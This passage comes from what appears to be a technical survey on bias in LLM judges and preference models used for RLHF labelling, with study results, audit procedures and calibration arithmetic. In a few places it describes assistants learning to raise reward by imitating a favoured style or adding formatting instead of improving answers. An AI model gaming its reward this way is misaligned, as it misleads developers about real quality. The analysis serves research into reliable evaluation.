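Later work has mostly examined how independent the panel members are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on questions with known answers, including whether one statement contradicts another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. By the formula above, an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of those 51 errors reflected a shared tendency to report contradictions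 that did not exist.

Judges seem slightly more independent when they compare preference pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between judges. Even a unanimous verdict from all ten provides no more evidence than that. Mixing model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families, but the full set of ten was still worth only 3.36 independent judges.

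A developer who ignores this will also be too confident about averages. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs cast 1,000 votes. If those votes were independent, their average would have a margin of error of 3 percentage points. With 3.51 effective judges, the margin is about 5 points.

Pooling judges can't supply knowledge that none of them has. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested whether judges could predict people's preferences between chatbot answers that contain advertising. A majority vote of eight judges matched the human label (A, B or tie) on 48% of items in one condition and 50% in another. A single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences did better.

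Leniency is another error that judges tend to share. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged feedback on faulty computer programs. They typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 14 judges each independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, a strict majority vote would catch about 1% of it, so voting would make the panel far more lenient than any of its members.

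*Beyond Consensus* proposes a minority veto, in which a few objections are enough to reject the feedback. With the same independent judges and a 4% false alarm rate, rejecting feedback when at least three of the 14 judges object would catch 72% of the invalid feedback and reject under 2% of the valid feedback. Real judges share errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the example shows that the voting rule can matter more than panel size. A veto suits principles with a definite test, such as whether a response contains dangerous instructions. It has no obvious counterpart when judges pick the better of two responses.

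### Nine strategies compared

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the study of position bias in 15 judges, compares many of these remedies on the same pairs. The nine strategies were:

- a plain prompt
- a rubric with five criteria
- written reasoning before the verdict
- order swapping, with a tie if the two verdicts disagree
- order swapping with a prompt that combines the rubric and written reasoning
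- a same-model ensemble, meaning three calls at different temperatures and a majority vote
- a panel of judges from different families
- a prompt with a reference answer
- a fuller combination of these methods

The five judges compared 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 200 misleading pairs from LLMBar, and up to 375 controlled pairs. Most of the controlled pairs isolate one feature, for instance by pairing the same answer in markdown and in plain prose, or a short answer with a version nearly three times as long. The judge should call a tie on these pairs, so the bias score is the share of verdicts for the feature minus the share against it.

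| Judge | Markdown, plain prompt | Greater length, plain prompt | Greater length, swapping with rubric and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 |

The markdown scores average over both answer orders. An earlier version of the paper always showed the markdown answer first and reported higher scores, from 0.76 to 0.92. Position bias was at most 0.04, though the tie option may have hidden a stronger bias.

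Some of the judges' preference for markdown may reflect readability rather than bias, since it was strongest on technical questions and weakest on creative writing, where Claude had no preference. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. But there were only two annotators, and they agreed with each other only about half the time.

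The next table gives each judge's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Swapping | Swapping with rubric and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.455 | 0.457 | 0.459 | 0.480 | 0.463 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.549 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.445 | 0.380 | 0.522 |
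| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.503 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.456 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

Combining swapping with a rubric and reasoning raised percentage agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama's gain of 4.5 points was significant only before correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had no significant gain. Flash had the highest agreement, at 71.0%, followed by Claude at 69.5%. That difference is well within the margin of error, but Claude cost $0.015 per verdict and Flash about $0.001.

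Some of the improvement may come from extra ties, which teach a preference model little. Swapping creates more ties, and the scoring counts a tie as correct if people also called one, as they did on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs. Four of the five judges called ties on only 3% or 4% of pairs with the plain prompt, but on 16% to 21% with the combined strategy. Claude's gain is more convincing because its ties fell from 24% to 12%, so it must have got better at picking winners.

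On LLMBar, where swapping with ties lowered accuracy, written reasoning was the best strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama.

The combined strategy also did not reliably reduce the preference for longer answers, which rose in four of the five judges and fell slightly in the fifth. Agreement with people can evidently improve while a surface preference like this one gets worse. With 50 pairs, the individual changes could be noise, though the pattern suggests that a judge asked to score completeness and depth may rate long answers higher.

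Swapping alone takes two calls and the same-model ensemble takes three. Swapping raised agreement by 4.7 points for Flash, 3.0 for Llama, 2.0 for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Pro, and only Flash's gain was significant before correction. Soumik doesn't test the ensemble for significance or recommend it for any task. The additive model gives a clear reason to prefer swapping, since two calls in opposite orders cancel k, while three calls to the same model in the same order all contain the same k, t and c. The three answers will also often be identical at the temperatures used (0 to 0.7).

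A panel of these five judges would have an average plain-prompt bias of +0.18 for length and +0.53 for markdown. The length bias partly cancels because the judges disagree about length. All five lean the same way on markdown, so averaging doesn't cancel that bias, and GPT-4o alone would be much less biased than the panel. Soumik's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may lean differently, but the calculation is easy to repeat with any set of judges.

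### A second model as auditor

Instead of voting, a second model can read the first judge's reasoning and then decide. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models*, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and models from other families as auditors. The prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people or leading experts preferred a wrong answer, an irrelevant remark about that answer, or the user's own opinion. The auditor saw the same cue and Qwen's reasoning and answer, but received no warning about bias.

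Across the four cues, accuracy on exam questions was 80.5% without an auditor and 82.4% with GPT-4o as the auditor. It reached 88.4% when a program chose, for each kind of cue, the auditor that had done best on that kind in a separate set of questions. Choosing this way requires knowing which cue is present, and a developer labelling ordinary responses usually won't know that.

A model that resists a cue when answering alone may still be a poor auditor. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of questions correctly when the prompt claimed that a majority supported a wrong answer, but its accuracy was only 40.0% when it audited Qwen on the same kind of question. Qwen's mistaken reasoning seems to have misled Kimi-K2.5.

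Even when auditing worked, there was little reason to keep the first judge. When the user stated an opinion, GLM-5 scored 88.5% alone and 89.0% as an auditor. On preference pairs with the same kind of cue, Qwen scored 25.5%, while GPT-4o scored 53.0% as its auditor and 58.5% alone. The auditor runs on every query, so in these cases a developer could have saved a call by using it as the only judge. Wang and colleagues assume the first judge is fixed for other reasons, such as a contract. Their experiments didn't cover answer order or length.

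### Judges that look for their own bias

Telling a judge to be fair had disappointing results in tests by Padolsey and by Li and colleagues. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* compares a prompt warning that names the specific bias with self-critique, in which the judge checks its first verdict for that bias and then decides again. It also tests an 8-billion-parameter critic that another team had trained to detect bias.

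The table shows three of the seven biases. For position bias, it gives the share of verdicts that stay the same when the two responses switch places. For the other two, it gives accuracy on pairs designed to mislead the judge. Each figure comes from about 500 pairs.

| Judge | Bias | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Position | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
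| | Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| | False citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Position | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| | Length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| | False citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Position | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |
| | Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| | False citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

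Self-critique beat the plain prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Most gains were under 5 points, but Gemma improved by 15 points on length bias. Warnings worked best against false citations and had almost no effect on length bias. Claude's self-critiques often identified a citation as fabricated but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Self-critique corrected 28 of Claude's 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62.

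A critique corrects length bias better when it names that bias. When Claude looked for "any systematic bias" instead, its accuracy on the length pairs was 94.8%, barely higher than with the plain prompt. For position bias, the general critique worked as well as the specific one. Attributing the first verdict to a different model made almost no difference, so the judge doesn't seem to favor a verdict because it is its own.

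These tests can't rule out overcorrection. In the new test sets for citations, confident wording and formatting, the answer with the added feature is always the wrong one, so a judge that marked down every citation would get a perfect score on the citation set. Real training data also contains good answers with real citations and useful headings. Before using either method, a developer should also test it on pairs where the longer or better formatted response is the correct choice.

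The trained critic did worse than its original paper suggested. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) reports that the critic raised accuracy by an average of 18.5% and consistency by 10.9%. But with all three newer judges, it lowered consistency when the answers were swapped, even though position was one of the four biases it was trained on. It also lowered accuracy in 5 of 9 tests on biases it was not trained on.

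The second stage can be a statistical model instead of a language model. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses pairs with human labels to adjust the judge's confidence until it matches the human preference rate within many groups at once. One group might be the pairs in which the first response is longer. If the judge is 80% confident on some of those pairs and people agree with it on 65%, the method lowers its confidence towards 65%. The paper proves a tighter limit on the remaining bias when the developer names the group than when the method infers it from the text. On five datasets, the method reduced calibration errors in both kinds of group and improved the judge's predictions. Because the method is fitted to human preferences, it would preserve any preference the annotators had for length or formatting.

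### Debate can make a judge less consistent

Judges that exchange responses lose any independence they had. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had one model give a verdict and a critic respond to it, for up to three rounds. They then changed the order of the answers, lengthened one, added a claim about majority opinion, or told the judge to reason first, and counted how often the final verdict stayed the same.

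Consistency fell after the first round of debate and mostly stayed lower. Before any debate, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 judging MT-Bench gave the same verdict 77.2% of the time when the order of the answers changed. After one round, it did so between 59.4% and 75.4% of the time, depending on the critic. When answers were lengthened, its consistency fell from 73.6% to between 60.6% and 66.0%. When GPT-4o-mini debated with itself, consistency fell by 13 percentage points for changes in order and 8 for lengthened answers.

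Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. That may be right, but their measure counts every changed verdict, including changes that simply repeating the debate would have produced. The critic's instructions also encouraged it to disagree with the judge, which would make verdicts less stable regardless of bias. Whether debate amplifies bias or only makes verdicts less stable, it doesn't look like a good way to produce labels.

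A meta-judge, which reads several independent verdicts, performed better. It was about as consistent as a single judge when it picked one of those verdicts, and more consistent when it wrote its own. Adding an agent whose internal computation doesn't depend on answer order also made debates more consistent, but it helped meta-judges less.

### Remedies, costs and evidence

The number of calls is per pair, compared with one plain query. Several of the cheapest methods also need a set of trusted labels.

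| Remedy | Distortion it removes | Calls | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Position, on average but not in single labels | 1 | Strong, follows from the arithmetic |
| Order swapping, averaged | Position, and option label if A always comes first | 2 | Strong, with proofs and many tests |
| Position effect estimated from a sample | The same | About 1.1 | Moderate, with mixed results outside the original tests |
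| Conversion to plain text | Most markdown effects | 1 | Follows from the method, little direct testing |
| Length correction with an anchor check | Length | 1, plus anchors | Moderate, harmful without the check |
| Clamping | Overconfidence after reasoning | 1 | Weak, mostly qualitative |
| Temperature scaling | Average overconfidence | 1, plus anchors | Moderate, can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones |
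| Calibration within groups | Position, length and family, relative to human choices | 1, plus human labels | Moderate, one recent paper |
| Random choice of principle | Quirks of one wording | 1 | Weak, qualitative |
| Repeated samples | Randomness only | 3 or more | Strong for noise, none for bias |
| Panel from several families | Biases that differ between judges | 1 per judge | Moderate, nine or ten judges worth two to four |
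| Swapping with rubric and reasoning | Position, and some errors of judgment | 2 | Moderate, clear gains for two of five older judges |
| Warning that names the bias | False citations, little effect on length | 1 | Mixed |
| Self-critique | Length, citations, sometimes position | About 3 | Moderate, one study that can't detect overcorrection |
| Audit by a second model | Misleading cues in the prompt | 2 | Weak, often no better than using the auditor as the judge |
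| Debate | None reliably | 3 or more | Some evidence of harm |

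## Checking a batch of labels before training on it

A developer can't tell from published bias figures which remedies a particular batch needs, because the same judge behaves differently on different material. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict after an order swap on 7.7% of pairs from MT-Bench but on 25.3% of pairs from JudgeBench. It is safer to test a few hundred pairs from the batch itself, changing one part of the feedback query at a time.

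### The procedure

| Test | What to do | Stop the training run if |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Draw 400 random pairs from the batch and label them with the usual query | The program can't read more than 2% of the answers |
| Repeat | Send the same query again | More than 15% of verdicts change |
| Swap | Exchange the responses, leaving A first | The first-shown rate is outside 40–60%, or changes exceed the repeat rate by 10 points and the pipeline asks only once per pair |
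| Rename | Use other option names, or put B before A | Changes exceed the repeat rate by 5 points |
| Reword | Paraphrase the principle | Changes exceed the repeat rate by 10 points |
| Rewrite | Make one response longer, or turn it into a list | The net shift towards the rewritten response exceeds that of a plain paraphrase by 5 points |
| Anchor | Compare the labels with 200 trusted ones | Accuracy is below what the developer needs, or 15 points lower when the shorter response is right |

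After stopping, the developer fixes the query or the way the program combines answers, then reruns the failed test. The 40–60% limit matches a validation protocol that Norman and colleagues propose. The other limits are only starting points, since the field has no agreed standards for them.

The whole audit takes about 3,400 queries, which cost less than $35 at under a cent each. Checking the rewrites and producing the trusted labels by hand will cost more.

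### Separating order from noise

Suppose 80 of the 400 pairs change winner after the swap, a flip rate of 20%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.039

or about 4 percentage points either way. It would be about 8 points with 100 pairs and 2 points with 1,600. If the batch mixes chat, coding and safety prompts, a separate figure for each requires a few hundred pairs of each kind.

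Now suppose 32 pairs, or 8%, get a different winner when the program repeats the query unchanged. Order then explains only part of the 20%. Subtracting the repeat rate leaves 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

To justify the subtraction, let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks response X when X comes first, and p₂ the probability that it picks X when X comes second.

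- Two calls in opposite orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).
- Two calls in the same order disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), averaged over the two orders.
- The difference is (p₁ − p₂)².

The 12 points are therefore the average squared effect of order on the judge's choice. Order might completely decide 12% of the pairs and have no effect on the rest, or it might shift the probability by 35 percentage points on every pair, since 0.35² is about 0.12.

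This calculation assumes that the sample includes both orders at random and that the calls are independent. The developer has to turn off response caching, or the program may receive the stored answer again and the noise will look like zero.

The noise rate varies a lot between judges. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons, while swapping the order changed 8.8% of its verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another, so order evidently caused most of those changes. But *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three commercial models on exam questions and found that, for two of them, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the question. It used two calls to measure each effect, which matters because a test with four different orders has more chances to find a disagreement than one repeat.

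Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a judge with a fixed version changed about 2.9% of its verdicts at that setting. Yagubyan found rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two judges and attributed them to the provider's servers. But the order of the responses also varied between those repeats, so some of the changes may come from position bias.

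### Reading the swap, rename and reword tests

Suppose that, of the 80 flipped pairs in the example, the judge picked the first response shown in both orders on 60 pairs and the second in both orders on 20. The first-shown rate is 50% + (15% − 5%) / 2 = 55%, which is within the limit. But order adds 12 points to the noise, so a pipeline that queries the judge once per pair should switch to querying in both orders. If it already averages the two orders, training can go ahead.

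A judge can pass the repeat test and still have a strong position bias. In Norman's tests, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect, yet favored one position in 69% of its verdicts.

The developer should also decide in advance how to count ties. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges gave the same verdict after the responses were swapped in 64.8% of comparisons on average. They chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0%, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. The remaining 16% presumably changed between a winner and a tie, so the flip rate would be 35% if those changes count as flips and 19% if they don't.

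For the rename test, 400 pairs are barely enough, because the margin of error on a 5-point excess is about 4 points. The reword test needs a person to confirm that the paraphrase means the same thing. For example, "safer" and "less harmful" may not be equivalent if one response is a refusal. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt meant to be equivalent, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so wording may not explain all five changes.

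### Rewriting one response

*Judge Reliability Harness*, by Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, describes free software that automates many of these tests. The software duplicates items, changes their layout, paraphrases them, and makes them longer or shorter. A person can edit or reject each rewrite before the judge sees it, and this review can be essential. In one test on records of AI agents carrying out tasks, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 rewritten records.

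Dev and colleagues tested four judges and found that none was reliable on every benchmark. Changes to blank lines, spacing and indentation caused the lowest average scores on two of the three benchmarks that included them. But most tests used only ten items, so a score of 80% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

The program should choose at random which response to rewrite. If it always rewrites the losing response, every random change of verdict will favour the rewrite, so noise will look like a bias towards rewritten responses.

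A plain paraphrase of the same length as the original is a useful control, because any rewriting can change a verdict. Suppose that, across the 400 pairs, 60 verdicts move towards the longer version and 20 move away from it, a net shift of 10%. If the paraphrase gains 30 verdicts and loses 22, its net shift is 2%. Length then accounts for about 8 percentage points, which is enough to stop the run.

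The audit also needs changes that should affect the verdict, or a judge that ignores the responses could pass. The RAND software rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared complete responses with truncated ones, and its five judges preferred the complete version 88–100% of the time.

### Comparing with trusted labels

The judge's verdicts alone are enough to estimate position bias, but not a preference for length, as Xu and colleagues proved. Estimating length preference also requires the anchor set. If the judge is 80% accurate, 200 anchors give a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points on that accuracy.

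The anchors should include difficult cases. For a judge that gives pass or fail verdicts, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests 10 outputs that should pass and 20 that should fail, with both obvious and subtle failures. For preference labels, the difficult cases would include pairs where the better response is only slightly better, or is shorter and plainer. With 30 examples, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

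Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 84.8% of the human verdicts but had a kappa of only 0.489. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't fully explain it. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 84.8% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Their percentage excluded pairs that people had called ties, while their kappa apparently included them. A developer should calculate both figures on the same pairs.

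Google's audit method also recommends chance-corrected measures, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, published on October 30. The method has three parts:

- Check the judge's stability by scoring the same output several times. Large differences suggest an ambiguous rubric.
- Compare its scores with those of human experts, correcting for chance, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most test items are good.
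- Use several evaluators. Separate ones can score separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and at least two different models should score the same output.

Google lists order among the known biases, but none of the three checks Lagonsin describes swaps the order of the responses. A position-biased judge like Qwen 3 8B would easily pass the stability check. The comparison with experts might reveal the bias, but only if the better response came first in some test pairs and second in others. Agreement between models is also weak reassurance, because models share many errors.

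### Results that mislead

Pairs of identical responses can understate position bias if the judge can call a tie, and very unequal pairs can hide it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports that the same model won all ten reruns in both orders, but notes that a clear difference in quality could mask a position effect on close pairs. A random sample of the batch avoids both problems.

Ties can make a judge look consistent. Suppose a judge calls a tie on 60% of pairs in both orders and changes its winner on half of the rest when the order is swapped. Its flip rate is 20% of all pairs, but 50% of the pairs where it picked a winner. The audit should report the tie rate and both flip rates.

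Ties created by the program are even more misleading. In the four-call test from *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, a Qwen judge at temperature 0 produced 929 even splits, and in 905 of them it chose the first position all four times.

Unreadable answers can look like bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe a debate experiment in which the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round answer. If that happened on 10% of queries, an unbiased judge would appear to choose A 55% of the time. They couldn't check how often this happened, because the program hadn't saved the original answers.

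Spelling mistakes can also change a bias measurement. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, studied judges that look for social stereotypes in text. They generated 3,822 responses to questions that didn't give enough information to answer, such as which of two workers lacked stamina. The judge decided whether each response pointed to one worker, the other or neither. The researchers then added typos, used informal spelling or removed punctuation, and asked again. The table shows how verdicts changed when about 30% of words had typos.

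| Judge | From "neither" to a person | From a person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Anyone counting named people as evidence of stereotyping would find more of it in the misspelled text. The effect was strong in the two weakest judges and close to even in GPT-5.4. Ryu and colleagues didn't have people check whether the misspelled versions kept their meaning, and they counted any move to a named person, whether or not it matched a stereotype.

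Their experiment didn't cover preference labels, but typos might turn ties into winners in the same way. A developer should therefore compare bias scores only between batches with similar text quality, and make sure the rewriting model doesn't correct spelling when it lengthens a response.

### JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench, a public benchmark from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, can help in choosing a judge before the audit. It covers twelve biases. Seven concern the response: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two concern the surrounding text: a claim that most people prefer one response, and a "let me think" remark inserted between the two responses. The other three are position, gender and race.

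The researchers started with pairs of responses that people had already compared. For most of the biases, a model added the feature that the bias favors to the worse response and removed it from the better one, and a stronger model discarded pairs whose ranking had changed. This left 4,504 tests. The table gives the percentage of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Judge | All biases | Length | Formatting | Position |
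|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| o4-mini | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 |
| Selene-1-Mini 8B | 23.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 15.1 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 31.6 | 59.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
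| Auto-J-13B | 38.5 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 15.5 |
| Prometheus-7B | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 11.4 | 12.5 | 22.2 | – |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 8B) | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | – |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 8B) | 20.6 | 22.2 | 46.8 | – |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 23.0 | 21.4 | 50.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 | – |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 25.0 | 30.8 | 40.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM | 26.6 | 31.8 | 38.4 | – |

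Seven of the judges have no position figure because they are preference models, so response order doesn't apply to them. Selene, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus are language models fine-tuned for judging, but they were no more resistant than the best general-purpose models.

These percentages include noise, because the benchmark never repeated a query unchanged to measure a noise rate that could be subtracted. Changes from wrong to right give some idea of how much noise there is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about 2% of all tests. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of about 22%. The net figures could understate the bias, because discarding doubtful pairs may have made the remaining ones easier.

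The researchers also trained judges on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. With Qwen2.5-7B as a written judge, this training reduced the share of correct verdicts that became wrong from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these pairs reduced it to 20.7%, so the pairs account for more than half of the improvement. They also lowered general accuracy a little, since the judge trained without them scored slightly higher on all four other benchmarks.

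The special training may have overcorrected the Qwen judge, teaching it to mark down citations and attractive formatting. After the training, the judge was right on 77.4% of the pairs with an added bias and 72.1% of the originals. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the pairs with an added bias were easier.

### What to store with each label

To repeat the audit later, a developer needs more than the pair and its label. The program should store:

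- the order of the responses
- the option names, and which response had which
- the exact principle and prompt template
- the judge's version and settings, and the date
- the raw probability of each option, before any rescaling, averaging or clamping
- the judge's full answer, whether the program could read it, and the rule for unreadable answers and ties

If the judge doesn't provide token probabilities, the program should keep every individual verdict, including repeats, because an average can't show whether order or noise caused a disagreement.

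Providers sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it, so a version name may not be enough to show that the judge is the same. A developer can check by sending the judge the same 100 stored queries before each new batch. If 8% of verdicts normally change on a repeat and 20% change this time, the judge has probably changed, and the developer should run the audit again.

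## Testing how much a trained preference model owes to the principle

Labels can pass an audit and still train a preference model that rewards the wrong things. The audit covers the judge's verdicts, but the assistant trains on the preference model's scores, and a distortion in the verdicts can be larger or smaller in the scores.

### Position bias in random and fixed order

When the order is random, position bias only weakens the signal that reaches the preference model. In the earlier example with k = 1.5, it shrank a gap of 0.5 to 0.30. When D is small, the share of the gap that survives is roughly

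4 × σ(k) × (1 − σ(k))

because σ(k) × (1 − σ(k)) is the slope of the logistic curve at k, and the slope at zero is 1/4. The last column of the table applies to sampled hard labels. It gives the number of verdicts that carry as much information as one verdict from an unbiased judge.

| Position term k | Share of the gap that survives | Verdicts for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
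| 0.5 | 94% | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 18% | 31 |
| 4.7 | 4% | about 780 |

The last row shows the size of the bias estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries. When a judge is that biased, randomizing the order prevents a false preference but leaves almost nothing to learn from.

The same factor shrinks any effect of length on the judge's labels, so position bias doesn't change the relative size of the principle's effect and length's effect. It makes both harder to distinguish from noise.

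A fixed order is worse because the bias then favours the same source in every label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) similarly argues, on theoretical grounds, that the effects of stress on human raters can survive averaging if they persistently push judgments in one direction.

If the response from the newer of two assistant models always comes first and k = 1.5, the preference model can add 1.5 points for features of the newer model's style, perhaps a short opening summary or a particular way of refusing. When two responses are equally good, it will then prefer the one in that style 82% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the assistant can gain the 1.5 points by imitating the style, without becoming any less harmful.

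This can only happen if the text reveals the source. When both responses are samples from the same model, as in Bai's pipeline, the wording doesn't correlate with position, and a fixed order does no more harm than a random one. A developer can check this by training a small classifier to guess from the text alone which response came first. If its accuracy on new pairs is no better than 50%, the text probably contains no features from which the preference model could learn the bias.

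A preference for length or formatting needs no such clue to the source, because both are visible in each response.

### A few hundred biased pairs are enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested in *From Lists to Emojis* how easily a preference model learns to prefer formatted responses. They started with up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels from GPT-4, and deleted every pair that contained the formatting being tested. They then added a small number of pairs in which a formatted response was preferred to the same response without the formatting. The preference models, based on Llama 3 8B, scored 200 test pairs whose responses differed only in formatting.

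| Biased pairs added | Prefers the bold version | Prefers the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The 0.70% addition is at most about 500 pairs. It has such a large effect partly because the rest of the data contains no formatting, whereas an ordinary dataset would include some pairs in which the formatted response loses. The experiment therefore shows how readily a preference model learns a formatting bias, but the same share of biased pairs in an ordinary dataset might produce a weaker one.

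A preference model trained on UltraFeedback without the deletions preferred bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge on the same kind of pair, preferred bold 89.5% of the time and lists 75.75%. The preference model seems to have inherited these preferences from the judge, although the UltraFeedback labels came from a different query, which asked for ratings of four separate qualities.

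Zhang and colleagues then used the preference models to train assistants. Even the assistant trained with the cleaned-data model used more bold and lists, and those trained with the models that had added bias used still more. Online training, in which the assistant writes new responses as it learns and the preference model scores them, needed less data to produce this effect than offline training, which uses a fixed set of scored responses. One round of online training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline training on 60,000, and later rounds produced more. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer, so an assistant whose new responses are repeatedly scored quickly learns to raise its scores through formatting.

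### Biases in finished preference models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in four preference models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. It tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 responses to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any traces of rewriting appeared in both. Three people also judged each pair.

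On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the preference models' choices and −0.12 with people's. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Lists caused the least disagreement, at about 15%, because people liked them too. Even so, a preference for lists is a problem for a developer whose principle is about harm, since a list is no less harmful than a paragraph.

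The Skywork data contains milder versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two responses had a list, the response with the list won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The models in the study preferred the list version 89.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues interpret this as the models amplifying a small imbalance.

Some of that increase would occur even if training worked perfectly. A preference model that has learned the 65.5% correctly gives lists an extra 0.64 points. If two responses are otherwise equal, the list version scores higher every time, so the measured preference is 100%. The correct gap for jargon is only 0.18 points, but the measured preference is also 100%. A win rate shows only how consistently a preference model favours a feature, so a developer who wants to know how much the feature adds to the assistant's reward should measure the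 average difference in score.

Efforts to remove length bias can also reverse it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent preference models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model. They generated three answers to each of a set of school maths problems:

- a correct answer, averaging 171 words
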